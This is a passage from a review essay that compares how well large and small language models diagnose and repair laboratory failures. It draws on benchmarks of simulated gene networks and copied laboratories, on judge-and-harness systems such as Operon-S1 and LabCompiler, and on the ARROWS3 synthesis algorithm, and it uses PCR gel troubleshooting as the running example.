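| | Diagnosis | Abnormal traits restored |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 55 | 100 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 | 25 | 65 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 20 | 90 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 20 | 90 |
| GPT-5.1 | 15 | 40 |
| GPT-4o | 7.5 | 10 |
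| Simple program that blocks each gene once | 10 | 70 |
| No repair at all | – | 15 |

With only 20 organisms, the margins of error reach ±24 points, so the order of the middle models means little, but every model repaired more organisms than it diagnosed. A repair can compensate for the fault by acting on a gene further down the chain. Doing nothing scores 15% because noise alone sometimes moves a borderline trait back into the healthy range.

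The same thing happens at the bench. If a substance in the sample inhibits the PCR enzyme, adding twice as much enzyme can bring the band back. The worker may conclude that the enzyme was weak and buy a new tube, but the next samples from the same extraction kit will fail again. This matters to a laboratory that runs the procedure every week, though it may not matter to someone who needs only one gel.

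Repairs also required little reasoning. The simple program, which contains no language model, restored more traits than three of the seven models did. A small model might therefore be useful for suggesting fixes even if it rarely finds causes.

### Evidence found but not used

Too little experimentation doesn't seem to explain why the models failed at diagnosis, because running more experiments didn't help any given model. Sessions with more experiments than the model's median ended in a correct diagnosis 26% of the time, compared with 29% for sessions with fewer. Models that ran more experiments did tend to diagnose better than those that ran fewer, with counts ranging from about 7 per session for GPT-4o to 24 for Opus 4.6.

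The available experiments could usually identify the true fault. Gogleva and colleagues simulated every possible fault and every permitted experiment in 60 organisms, and only seven organisms had a rival fault that no experiment could distinguish from the true one.

In 43 organisms, the starting symptoms also fitted at least one fault other than the real one, and some experiment could rule that fault out. The models ran such an experiment in 91% of their sessions on these organisms, but named the right fault in only 30% of the sessions where they ran one. They typically ran 16 more experiments after first seeing the evidence, so they had time to consider it.

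About 24% of the models' experiments were discriminating, compared with 19% for experiments picked at random. At the random rate, 18 experiments, about the average number here, would include at least one discriminating experiment 98% of the time, so the 91% is not a sign of good planning.

In one session, the model tested in three ways whether a gene called G008 was at fault. All three results fitted the true fault better than a fault in G008, although none was decisive. Fourteen experiments later, the model still diagnosed a fault in G008, and its repair worked. It then ran an experiment that refuted this diagnosis, with a reading of 0.60 where a fault in G008 would have given 0.79, but it could no longer change its answer.

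Models correctly diagnosed the fault 71% of the time when they had both raised and lowered the activity of the faulty part, compared with 4% when they had only raised or only lowered it. They never correctly named a part they hadn't tested.

The second direction could matter when one gene drives another. Suppose gene A is stuck at its maximum level and drives gene B, which raises a trait. Lowering either gene lowers the trait, so a model that only lowers genes can't identify which one is at fault. Raising A changes nothing, while raising B may raise the trait further. For a blank gel, the equivalent test is to run the sample both diluted and concentrated. A band only in the diluted sample suggests an inhibitor or too much template, and a band only in the concentrated one suggests too little template.

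This doesn't prove that telling a model to test in both directions would raise its accuracy to 71%, because, as Gogleva and colleagues point out, a model that has already identified the right gene as a candidate may test it more thoroughly. Still, the instruction takes almost no effort to add to a checklist, and a small model could follow it as easily as a large one.

### Reading a finished record

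To find the weak step, Gogleva and colleagues took the log of one finished session for each of the 43 organisms, nearly all of them by Opus 4.6, and cut it off just before the diagnosis. All seven models then read the same logs, so the choice of experiments no longer depended on the model. The researchers asked about each log in three ways:

- They named the true fault and a rival, and gave the result that each would produce in every logged experiment.
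- They named the two faults but gave no predicted results.
- They named no faults and simply asked what was wrong.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers, along with each model's score when it had run its own experiments on the same organisms.

| Model | Faults and predictions given | Faults given | Log only | Own experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 65 | 58 | 58 |
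| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100 | 58 | 47 | 44 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95 | 70 | 49 | 28 |
| GPT-4o | 98 | 74 | 37 | 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 91 | 56 | 42 | 12 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 95 | 51 | 51 | 16 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 88 | 53 | 77 | 26 |

When given the predictions, the models easily found the experiment that separated the two faults. They did much worse without the predictions. Guessing between two faults would score about 50%, so with only 43 logs, the four models' scores of 58% or below could be due to chance. The pattern was the same with logs from Qwen 3.5's sessions.

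Given the likelihood of a result under each possible cause, the models could update the probability of each cause as Bayes' rule describes, but they struggled to work out those likelihoods themselves. Gogleva and colleagues conclude that this is the step at which diagnosis fails.

Qwen 3.5's scores complicate that conclusion. It named the right fault in 77% of the logs when choosing among about 40 possibilities, but in only 53% when choosing between two. A model that can do the first should be able to do the second. The form of the question may have affected how carefully the model reasoned, and the limit of 1,024 tokens per answer left little room to work through 22 experiments. The middle column may therefore understate what these models could do with more tokens.

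The models also read too much into weak results. In a separate test, they saw a single result that both faults explained about equally well. They called it uninformative in only 30% to 53% of their answers, and in the rest they mostly picked the fault whose prediction was slightly closer. When asked whether to keep or change a working hypothesis after such a result, they changed it in 5 to 13 of 43 cases.

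Field knowledge could replace reasoning when a model predicts what each cause would produce. The large models had to derive their predictions here, since no model could have learned about these imaginary organisms from books. But the training data of a model trained on PCR failures may include many examples of an inactive enzyme spoiling the positive control too, so the model can recall that prediction. SynthPert's results on gene activity suggest that a small model can learn such predictions, though a small specialist would still have to derive them for causes outside its training data.

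### The length of the record

Each log was only 1,000 to 1,500 tokens long, about 1% of what even the smallest Gemma 4 model accepts, and would fit on two or three printed pages. The large models' mistakes therefore can't be due to the length of the logs.

A real notebook is much longer, and a small model that has to search one could have both problems. In Google DeepMind's long-text test, the smallest Gemma 4 models did much worse than the largest. Length can hinder a small model, but the laboratory can often avoid this by writing one line per experiment, as in these logs.

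Whoever condenses the record risks deciding in advance what matters. The Glasgow physicists who tried 20 ways of hanging a sapphire crystal could have summarised them all in a table, but it would probably have had no column for the crystal's quality, which was the problem.

More results also mean more chances to misread one. If its errors are independent, a model that reads each result correctly 99% of the time gets all 22 right in 80% of investigations. At 95% per result, it gets all 22 right in only 32%. A small difference in reliability on single questions can therefore become large over a series, although a good troubleshooter will catch some errors by repeating an experiment.

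### Experiments in copies of real laboratories

Imaginary organisms leave out most of what makes laboratory work difficult, such as scarce samples and faulty pipettes. *TwinLab-Bench* (Wan and Zhu, 2026) comes closer to real laboratory work with 52 tasks, nearly all built directly on the records of real laboratories. The model under test receives the notebooks, data and interim conclusions that a laboratory had at a certain point. It then requests experiments in ordinary language, within a budget.

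A second language model simulates the laboratory. If the real laboratory ran the experiment, the model looks up the recorded result. Otherwise, it runs a program that Wan and Zhu based on the laboratory's measurements. To check these programs, they rebuilt three of them without the data for some recorded conditions, then tested them on those conditions. The median error was 0.7% for conditions within the range of the remaining data and 2.5% for conditions outside it.

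A third model marks the final report against what the laboratory later found. Each task has a few core points, and a report that misses any of them scores zero. The strongest model, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 45.0 out of 100. An expert's series of experiments, which Wan and Zhu replayed from the records, averaged 97.8, so the tasks are solvable.

Wan and Zhu tested whether models could pass by reasoning from the notebooks alone. They gave Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-flash a budget of zero on the 33 tasks whose starting material lacked the decisive data, and neither model passed any. With the normal budget, DeepSeek-flash passed six of these tasks, and 28 were each passed by at least one of the tested models. This is a good reason to doubt that single-reply tests such as ProtocolQA measure the whole skill of troubleshooting.

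Opus 5.5 scored zero on 16 of the tasks that need experiments, and 12 of these failures came from its decisions about what to test. In seven, it accepted an explanation without testing it against an alternative. In four, it settled on a procedure based on weak early evidence, and in one it used up a scarce material too soon. The other four failures came from mistakes in reading or reporting results.

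In one task, a sugar assay on oyster tissue read about 30% low. Opus 5.5 checked the pipettes with water and ruled them out, but never tested the transfer of one microlitre of sample, which was delivering only about 70% of the intended amount. Another task was to find out why tiny pieces of coral tissue yielded so little RNA. Opus 5.5 never ran the basic positive control of trying the extraction kit on fresh tissue, though some was on the list of available materials.

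These failures look different from those in the gene networks, where the models usually had the decisive evidence and misused it. This is probably because about a fifth of all possible experiments in the gene networks could distinguish between the competing hypotheses, so the models came across one by accident. In a real laboratory, very few of the possible experiments would reveal a bad one-microlitre transfer, and someone has to think of the right one.

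Opus 5.5 also misused evidence from experiments it had planned carefully. It wrote a plan before each run, and Wan and Zhu found 11 decisions that were stated in full in the plan but still lost marks. In nine, the model carried out the experiment as planned but then drew the wrong conclusion or misreported the result. In one, it regrew a line of cells twice, saw poor growth both times and still called the line normal.

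A larger budget rarely helped. Of 21 failed runs by Opus 5.5, only eight had spent at least 90% of their budget. Wan and Zhu repeated those eight with twice the budget, and two passed. Of the six that failed again, three left more than 30% of the new budget unspent. On the tasks that charge for experiments, successful runs typically used the whole budget, while failed runs used about 85% of it. In the failed runs, the model seems to have stopped because it had settled on an explanation rather than because it had run out of experiments.

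### How much smaller models lose

Wan and Zhu tested 13 general models, including several cheap ones, but none tuned for laboratory work. The table shows some of these models, all at the "high" reasoning setting. Each cost covers all 52 tasks.

| Model | Troubleshooting (5 tasks) | Checking conclusions (37) | Research campaigns (10) | All tasks | Cost (US$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 40.0 | 47.0 | 40.0 | 45.0 | 424 |
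| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40.0 | 40.3 | 40.0 | 40.2 | 141 |
| GPT-6.1-sol | 60.0 | 25.8 | 39.5 | 31.7 | 46 |
| GPT-6-astra | 58.0 | 27.4 | 29.1 | 30.7 | 309 |
| DeepSeek-flash | 38.0 | 14.9 | 30.0 | 20.0 | 12 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 19.0 | 17.6 | 19.8 | 18.1 | 83 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 0.0 | 10.0 | 19.8 | 10.9 | 6 |
| GPT-6-luna | 0.0 | 7.0 | 29.1 | 10.6 | 3 |

The troubleshooting tasks require a model to find the cause of a clear failure and give a working procedure, which is the skill in question. There are only five tasks, so each is worth 20 points. A model that could solve a quarter of such problems would fail all five 24% of the time. The zeros for the two cheapest models are therefore weak evidence, and so is GPT-6.1-sol's lead.

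The scores over all tasks are more reliable, and they suggest that cheaper models fall further behind when they have to run experiments than when they answer in writing. On Sivakumar and colleagues' written protocol tasks, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 88% as high as the larger Sol. Here, GPT-6-luna scored about a third as high as GPT-6-astra. However, the two comparisons use models from different generations, and the marking exaggerates the gap here because a report passes only if every core point is right. If a report has four core points, a model that gets each one right 80% of the time passes 41% of tasks, and one that gets each right 60% of the time passes 13%.

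GPT-6-luna did as well as GPT-6-astra on the research campaigns, which require a procedure that reaches a goal, but much worse at deciding which of a laboratory's conclusions were true. With only ten campaigns, this pattern could be due to chance, but it resembles the gap between repair and diagnosis in the gene networks.

Price is also an unreliable guide to ability. DeepSeek-flash scored slightly higher than Kimi K3.1 Pro at about a seventh of the cost, and averaged 19.7 over three complete runs. It also played the role of the laboratory and marked the reports, which might have given it an advantage, but Opus 5.5 gave the same verdict on 19 of 20 reports. A low price doesn't mean a model has 30 billion parameters or fewer, so these scores are only indirect evidence about models that run on a laboratory's own machine.

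Longer reasoning clearly improved scores. Between the medium and high reasoning settings, Opus 5.5 rose from 30.9 to 40.2 and Sonnet 5.5 from 16.5 to 28.7. GPT-6-luna nearly doubled its score, but only from 5.4 to 10.6. Each model has the same parameters at both settings, so the improvement probably comes from better use of its existing knowledge.

An earlier test, SciGym, compared larger and smaller language models from the same developers on simulated cell chemistry. Duan, Lu and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Measuring Scientific Capabilities of Language Models with a Systems Biology Dry Lab*. They built it from published mathematical models of reactions in living things. The language model receives data showing how the amount of each substance changes over time, but not which reactions connect the substances. It can change the starting amounts, rerun the simulation and analyse the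 data with its own code for up to 20 rounds.

The table shows average results on 137 small systems. The first score measures how far the model's proposed system departs from the true one when both run (0 is perfect). The second measures how accurately the model identified the reactions, taking into account both misses and false alarms (1 is perfect).

| Larger and smaller model | Error, larger | Error, smaller | Reactions found, larger | Reactions found, smaller |
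|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | 0.46 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 3.5 Haiku | 0.36 | 0.63 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

All six models did better with experiments than without, so the smaller ones could learn from results too. But the larger model did better than the smaller one in every pair, and all six got worse as the systems grew. For GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the error rose from about 0.1 with two reactions to 0.55 with ten. These models are from 2024 and 2025, and current ones would probably score higher.

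The models were especially bad at finding substances that speed up or slow down a reaction without being used up in it. An inhibitor in a PCR sample is one example. To find such a substance, an experimenter has to vary its amount and check whether the reaction's speed changes, whereas a substance that the reaction consumes can be found because its amount falls. A real inhibitor would be harder to find than a simulated one, because Duan and colleagues' simulations have no noise and include measurements at many time points.

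Knowledge of the subject may narrow the gap between weaker and stronger models. *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026) reports tests of models that searched for the best settings over repeated trials. Claude Haiku, Anthropic's smaller model, trailed stronger models on an artificial problem with ten variables, where background knowledge didn't help. The gap was smaller when the task was to tune a machine-learning program or raise the yield of a chemical reaction. That fits the view that domain training can make up for some weakness in reasoning, though Haiku had not been tuned for the subject in these tests.

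### Training a small model to use feedback

Direct evidence about small models comes mostly from searches for good experimental settings. *LEAPBench* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 55 such tasks, mostly from biology, such as finding good conditions for growing cells or fermenting a product. In each of up to 30 rounds, the model proposes settings and a statistical model based on published experiments returns a score.

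The researchers measured how quickly each model improved as well as where it ended up. If $r_s$ is the score in round $s$, efficiency over $T$ rounds is in essence the average of the best score so far:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_{s\le t} r_s$$

Suppose two models start with a score of 0.5 and jump to 0.9, one in round 7 and the other in round 15. After 30 rounds their final scores are equal, but their efficiencies are 0.82 and 0.71. The difference matters to a laboratory because eight more rounds of growing cells can take months. Pareto's *Introducing LEAPBench* reports that ranking models by efficiency instead of final score changed the winner on 53% of the biology tasks.

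The comparison was a standard statistical method, GP-UCB, that has no knowledge of biology. It fits a smooth surface to the results so far, which gives a predicted score $\mu(x)$ and an uncertainty $s(x)$ for any settings $x$. It then tries the settings with the highest value of

$$\mu(x) + \kappa\, s(x)$$

where $\kappa$ sets how strongly it prefers unexplored settings. When the variables had no labels, the best large model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, beat this method on 64% of tasks. The small model Llama 3.1 8B beat it on only 11%. For pure searching, then, a laboratory would do better to run the statistical method, which needs very little computing power, than to ask an untrained small model.

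The researchers then trained the small model on more than 5,000 recorded searches from 29 biology tasks, using reinforcement learning that rewarded efficiency. It became more efficient on 14 of 21 tasks it had not trained on, some of them from education instead of biology. This is the most direct evidence that a small model can be trained to learn from results, but it is not strong. If training had made no difference, the model would still improve on at least 14 of 21 tasks by chance about one time in ten.

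Van Dijk and Vrkic (2026), in *SciDesignBench*, also trained a small model on feedback, but to produce designs that meet a target, such as a dosing schedule that gives a certain drug level in the blood. A simulator scored each design, and the scores served as rewards during training. Qwen3-8B then succeeded on 36% of dosing tasks, up from 24%, and gained 11 and 17 percentage points in two other areas. The model had learned from many earlier searches during training, which is useful for familiar problems. But it made only one attempt at each test task, so the results don't show that it can adjust when its first attempt fails.

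Even in large models, finding a cause through a series of experiments is a separate ability from answering correctly in one attempt. Among the large general models that van Dijk and Vrkic tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was best with one attempt, and Claude Opus 4.6 was best after 20 rounds of feedback. *EvaLearn* (2025), a test in which models solve a series of related problems, likewise found that models that started out stronger had no clear advantage in learning across all its tasks. A laboratory that wants a model for long investigations therefore shouldn't choose one by its score on single questions.

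Specialised training may matter more here than size. *Biology-in-the-loop* (2026) compares models on CRISPR screens, in which researchers switch off many genes to find the few that affect a trait. It reports that large language models chose better genes when they could see which earlier choices had worked, but that AssayFormer, a model trained specifically to adapt to such results, consistently beat them and gained more from the feedback. AssayFormer searches for genes and doesn't explain failures, so its task is narrower than a troubleshooting assistant's would be.

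Specialist training on published papers could also make a model worse at learning from results. In LEAPBench, telling models the real names of the variables hurt their performance on biology tasks more often than it helped. The effect was clearest on six tasks where the most common setting in the literature is not the best one. Models that knew the names kept returning to the common setting even when the feedback indicated that another was better. A small model trained on thousands of protocols could be even more likely to suggest the usual annealing temperature when fixing a persistent failure requires an unusual one.

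All this training rewards a model for reaching a good result, which is closer to repair than to diagnosis. A model trained this way might learn to fix every blank gel by adding more enzyme. To teach diagnosis, a developer would have to reward the model for naming the true cause, but laboratories have few failures with confirmed causes. Gogleva and colleagues' imaginary organisms could supply as many practice cases as needed, because the fault is recorded in the program, which can mark the answer without a laboratory experiment. A small model might learn from them to test a suspected cause in both directions and to work out what results each possible cause would produce. The developer would then have to check whether the model did the same with a real failure, where nobody has told it that there is exactly one fault.

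## Small models as one part of a larger system

A small model that can't find the cause of a failure by itself could still help with part of the job. A large model could make the diagnosis and the small one check it, or people could list the possible causes in advance and have the small model choose among them. On this view, a middle position in the dispute, open-ended diagnosis may be too hard for a small model, but much of troubleshooting consists of narrower questions.

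### A small judge beside a large model

The most direct test of this position is *Operon-S1* (Hou, Yang and colleagues, 2026), from the company Genoria AI. It paired an agent that does the work with a separate model that judges it. The agent, ProtoPilot, runs on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a much larger general model, and does all the reading, coding and writing. The judge, LAYA, has 322 million parameters and runs on an ordinary processor without a graphics card. It takes a short summary of the situation and a question with fixed options, and gives each option a probability.

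The harness, the software around the two models, triggers questions at 13 decision points, such as when a command fails or the agent finishes an answer. On a multiple-choice question, it acts only if the top option has a probability of at least 0.6 and leads the next by at least 0.2. When it acts, it sends the agent a message the researchers wrote in advance, which can name something to check but never gives the answer. For a blank gel, the harness could prompt the agent to check whether its proposed change would explain the empty lanes, but it couldn't suggest that the annealing temperature is wrong.

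LAYA typically answered a question during a run in less than a second, while one step of the agent took 8 to 34 seconds. When DeepSeek answered the same questions itself, they made up 8% to 35% of the cost of a task. Using a small model as the judge is therefore very cheap, but it can also make answers worse. On a test about DNA sequences, adding LAYA turned ten right answers into wrong ones and corrected none. On ProtocolQA2, where the agent has to find the planted error behind a failed experiment, adding LAYA made almost no difference at first.

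### How the large model went wrong

Hou and colleagues had designed their questions for data analysis, so they examined the agent's errors on protocol questions. On 62 of the ProtocolQA2 questions, with about 17 attempts at each, the agent gave 780 right answers and 280 wrong ones. Fourteen of these questions accounted for 191 of the wrong answers. The agent failed those 14 about four times in five and the others about one time in nine, so asking it the same question again would rarely have helped.

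The table lists the mistakes they found, with PCR examples added as illustrations. The first three kinds made up most of the wrong answers.

| Mistake | What it might look like with a blank gel |
|---|---|
| Blaming a noticeable but standard setting | Calling a normal number of cycles too low |
| Placing the fault at the wrong step | Blaming the gel when the error is in the mixing |
| Using only some of the controls | Suspecting the enzyme although the positive control worked |
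| Following a second oddity | Pursuing an unusual but harmless tube size |
| Restoring the wrong value | Seeing that 78°C is too hot but changing it to 68°C instead of 58°C |
| Missing an absent or swapped reagent | Not noticing that nobody adds the primers |
| Trusting an altered reference value | Accepting a wrong primer temperature printed in the protocol |

Someone who reads the finished answer could catch several of these without knowing the true cause. Hou and colleagues therefore wrote a "protocol profile", a version of the harness for laboratory protocols, which asks LAYA three yes-or-no questions about the answer:

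- Does it name one step, reagent or setting and a concrete change?
- Does the step it cites match the text of the protocol?
- Would the change explain the failed result and fix it?

The agent has to recheck its answer once if the probability of a yes is below 0.25 for either the question about a concrete change or the question about the failed result. The harness only records the reply to the question about matching text, because in trial runs that reply hadn't separated right answers from wrong ones. An agent can quote a step accurately and still be wrong to blame it for the failure.

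The profile also changes the steps before the answer. LAYA first picks the field of laboratory work and suggests "skills", which are written instructions the agent can load. If the agent fails to open the protocol document, a fixed reminder lists the tools that can read it. The profile switches off several checks meant for data analysis.

### A gain without a diagnosis

The agent alone scored 0.744 on ProtocolQA2, where 1 is perfect. The table shows how much the protocol profile changed this score with each of three judges. JEV is a commercial decision model that runs on its maker's servers.

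| Judge | Rounds | Change in score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAYA | 2 | +0.060 | 0.014 to 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3 | +0.035 | −0.002 to 0.073 |
| JEV | 3 | +0.011 | −0.023 to 0.045 |

With LAYA, the agent solved seven or eight more of the 125 questions and took about 8% fewer steps. But Hou and colleagues made LAYA abstain from all three questions about the finished answer, because on trial protocols it had rated vague answers as more specific than specific ones. The gain must therefore have come from the opening advice, the reminder, the silenced checks or chance. The agent gained less with the judges that did answer the three questions, although the intervals overlap. The paper doesn't include a run with the profile but no judge, which would show how much LAYA contributed.

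The gain is also uncertain. Hou and colleagues designed the profile after seeing results on ProtocolQA2 and tuned it on half of the questions, so they call the result exploratory. On the other half, the gain was 0.055, with an interval from −0.011 to 0.129, which includes zero. The result is modest evidence that a large model diagnoses better inside a harness suited to the task, but it provides no evidence that a model with 322 million parameters can diagnose problems.

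### Training the judge on synthetic faults

Hou and colleagues needed faulty protocols with known causes to teach LAYA to answer the questions it had failed. Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 128 protocols and DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote 26, covering ten fields of laboratory work and a general category. Each protocol came with four to six faults, and each fault came with its correction and the observation it would produce. A program then checked that each faulty version differed from the clean one in exactly one line, at the stated step.

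Because the fault's location is known, software can produce answers that are right or wrong by construction. If the fault is an annealing temperature of 78°C, the training set could include these four answers:

| Type of answer | Example |
|---|---|
| Correct | Lower the annealing temperature in step 4 from 78°C to 58°C |
| Wrong step | Use fresh enzyme in step 2 |
| Right step, misquoted | Step 4 says 87°C; lower it to 58°C |
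| Vague | Optimise the PCR conditions |

These examples need no human labeling, and their labels don't rely on a model's opinion. Hou and colleagues kept whole topics out of training to use in the test. They also checked the protocols for eight-word sequences that appear in the ProtocolQA2 questions or answers and found none.

The table shows the share of decisions that LAYA got right on the topics kept out of training.

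| Decision | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Field of laboratory work | 0.11 | 0.53 |
| Type of answer the task needs | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Which skill to load | 0.04 | 0.46 |
| Whether a given skill is relevant | 0.53 | 0.68 |

Training improved all four decisions, but they only sort the problem and fetch instructions. Hou and colleagues report no accuracy for the three questions about the finished answer, which are much closer to diagnosis. They also ran every benchmark with the untrained LAYA, so nobody knows yet whether the trained version helps the agent. The 0.11 for choosing the field is about what guessing among 11 categories would give, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that the untrained model chose fields correctly on synthetic protocols.

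Training made LAYA's choices more consistent. When the researchers reordered the options, the untrained model changed 37% of its answers, while a later version, trained on a different mix of synthetic decisions, changed 6%.

The method could give a laboratory thousands of practice cases, but the fault would always be in the written text, as it is in tests with planted errors.

### Stored experience instead of further training

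A second system improves protocol repair without training any model. *LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes software that turns written protocols into instructions for people and laboratory machines. It first uses DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a large general model, to look for errors in the protocol. The model names the defect and proposes the smallest change that would fix it. The system then checks whether the change removes the defect, leaves everything else intact and fits the other steps. If a check fails, the model gets the feedback and tries again, up to 12 times. If the protocol lacks information and the model can't justify filling it in, the system leaves the question for a person.

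Li and colleagues then added a memory. The system tried to repair 400 faulty protocols, compared its attempts with the correct versions, and recorded general lessons, such as the signs of a particular error and how to correct it. The researchers froze this memory before testing.

They tested the system on 2,000 new protocols with planted errors and on 259 protocols containing errors made by teams in iGEM, a student synthetic biology competition. The repair score gives full credit for a complete repair and half for a partial one. Two other language models did the marking, and experts who re-marked a sample gave similar scores on average.

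| | Fault type, planted (%) | Repair, planted | Fault type, real (%) | Repair, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone | 50.8 | 35.9 | 43.6 | 39.5 |
| With repeated checks | 66.9 | 46.9 | 54.4 | 45.8 |
| With checks and memory | 77.6 | 54.0 | 76.8 | 55.5 |

Claude Opus 5, which was better than DeepSeek-V4-Pro without help, averaged 64.9% and 45.4 on the planted errors. The checks therefore brought DeepSeek-V4-Pro level with Claude Opus 5, and the memory put it ahead. In a separate comparison on 400 protocols, repeating the checks raised the repair score from 40.9 to 47.0. Most of that gain came from wrong values and contradictory steps, where another part of the protocol often contains the evidence. Repeating the checks added less than two points for missing steps.

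The memory's gain on real errors is encouraging because the system built it only from planted errors. More examples might help, since the repair score rose by about three points with the first 200 and four with the next 200. A busy laboratory could collect 400 diagnosed cases in a few years. Its staff could also read and correct the stored lessons and try them with a newer model, whereas they would have to repeat any fine-tuning for that model.

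LabCompiler works with four types of fault: a wrong value or reagent, a missing step, a contradiction between steps, and a vague instruction. With the memory, it correctly labelled 93.8% of the protocols that had a missing step, but its repair score on them was only 44.4. It chooses the label from the four types, but to repair the protocol it has to work out which step is missing, without a fixed list of options.

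Here too the defect is always in the text, but the model receives no failed result, so it has no symptom to reason from. Li and colleagues haven't yet tested the repaired protocols in a laboratory. They also used only one underlying model, so it's unclear whether a model with 8 billion parameters could use the same memory.

### Learning from failed runs without a language model

A program that chooses from a closed list of options may not need a language model. One example is ARROWS3, an algorithm for solid-state synthesis, in which chemists mix powders and heat them until they react to form a new material. These reactions usually fail because the powders first form some other stable compound, which keeps the reaction from going further. Szymanski, Nevatia and colleagues designed ARROWS3 to find out where a reaction went wrong and choose different starting powders, called precursors (*Autonomous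 and dynamic precursor selection for solid-state materials synthesis*, 2023).

The user supplies the target material, the available precursors, a range of temperatures and a heating time. ARROWS3 lists every combination of precursors that could add up to the target and ranks them by the energy the reaction would release, using a database of computed energies. The chemists heat the top-ranked mixtures at several temperatures, and software identifies the compounds in each product from its X-ray diffraction pattern. ARROWS3 then works out which pairs of compounds reacted and how much energy is left for forming the target:

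$$\Delta G' = \Delta G_{\text{initial}} - \Delta G_{\text{intermediate}}$$

Here $\Delta G_{\text{initial}}$ is the energy change from the precursors to the target, and $\Delta G_{\text{intermediate}}$ is the part already used to form the intermediate compound. More negative values mean a stronger drive to react. In one search, a mixture started at −58 meV per atom but had only −6 left after heating to 400°C, because an unwanted phosphate had formed. ARROWS3 then ranked lower all untested mixtures in which the same pairs of compounds would meet. The eighth set of precursors still had −24 left at that stage and produced the target without the competing form that had spoiled earlier attempts.

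To compare ARROWS3 with other methods, Szymanski and colleagues ran all 188 possible experiments for a copper oxide called YBCO, of which only ten gave a pure product. ARROWS3 found all ten within 87 experiments. Two general-purpose search methods, which treated the precursors as unrelated labels, needed 164 and 167 on average. Testing in random order would take about 172, so those methods learned almost nothing useful from the failures. ARROWS3 needed only 70 experiments when the researchers applied more human knowledge and removed barium carbonate, which decomposes only above the temperatures they were using.

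ARROWS3 can't choose a remedy that isn't on its list, and this limited what it could fix in a later study at a robotic laboratory. In *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) used ARROWS3 when recipes based on the literature had failed. It improved the yield of nine materials, six of which the earlier recipes hadn't produced at all. But the laboratory never obtained 17 of its 57 targets, and slow reactions hindered 11 of those. Chemists usually deal with a slow reaction by heating the powder for longer or at a higher temperature, or by regrinding it partway through. ARROWS3 couldn't choose any of these. When the researchers reground the failed samples by hand and heated them further, they obtained two more targets.

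The algorithm also depends on each result being read correctly, since a misidentified compound would add a false reaction to its records. Leeman, Liu and colleagues criticised the robotic laboratory's results partly on these grounds in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024). They concluded that two thirds of the materials it was reported to have made were probably known compounds with a less orderly arrangement of atoms.

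### Who frames the questions

All three systems depend on questions that people framed beforehand. Hou and colleagues wrote LAYA's options and the messages to the agent. Li and colleagues chose the four fault types and the checks. The designers of ARROWS3 decided that it should look for a reaction that uses up too much energy, and its user supplies the precursors and temperatures.

Listed answer options seem to make troubleshooting questions much easier. Li and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Sol answered 83% of 108 ProtocolQA questions correctly when it could choose from such options. It scored 43.5% on OpenAI's open-answer version. Differences in marking and refusals may explain part of this gap of about 40 points, but the gap is far larger than the gain from LabCompiler's checks on the multiple-choice version, where LabCompiler scored 86% and DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone scored 80%.

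Framing can be done before an investigation starts. An experienced colleague, perhaps with a large model's help, could spend a day making a table of the possible causes of a blank gel, the checks for each, how long each check takes and the result each cause would produce. The laboratory could then use the table for years. It would also remove the need to predict what each fault would produce, which was the hardest step for Gogleva and colleagues' models.

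### Removing the large model

Without its large model, Operon-S1 would have nothing to check, because LAYA can't propose a cause. It could in principle check a student's diagnosis, because the three questions would be the same, but it would first have to answer them reliably. LabCompiler would still have its checks and stored lessons, but it would need another model to write the repairs. Only ARROWS3 would work as before, because chemists have a large database of computed reaction energies. Nothing comparable exists for most failures with cells or enzymes.

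For a routine procedure such as PCR, the table of causes could replace that database. A small local model would turn the researcher's notes into entries such as "ladder visible, control working". An ordinary program would then apply Bayes' rule and the ordering rule, and the small model would explain the suggested test. This system might handle familiar failures well, but it would miss an inhibitor in the sample if nobody had put one in the table.

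The system therefore has to recognise when a case is unfamiliar and pass it on to a large model or an experienced colleague. Take the invented specialist that solves 80% of familiar failures and 20% of unfamiliar ones, and the generalist that solves 65% and 50%. Suppose half the cases are familiar, and the system sends each case to the better model with probability $q$. The share it solves is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[0.80q + 0.65(1-q)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[0.50q + 0.20(1-q)\right] = 0.425 + 0.225q$$

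With perfect sorting, the pair solves 65% of cases, compared with 57.5% for the generalist alone. With random sorting, it solves 54%. Adding the specialist improves accuracy only if the system sorts more than two thirds of the cases correctly. A laboratory might still accept a small loss of accuracy in return for privacy or lower cost.

A small model's confidence may be a poor guide for this sorting. When the untrained LAYA classified software errors during the benchmarks, its stated confidence differed from its accuracy by 36 percentage points on average. Training reduced this gap on other decisions, but mostly in tests that resembled the training data, so it may help less with unfamiliar failures.

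The program that applies Bayes' rule can give a warning that doesn't depend on the model's confidence. It could stop and signal that help is needed whenever the full series of results had less than, say, a 1 in 50 chance under the listed causes, as in the example of the hidden inhibitor. Some familiar failures would also set off the warning by chance, but asking a colleague a needless question takes much less time than another week of repairs from the wrong list.

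## From written answers to working experiments

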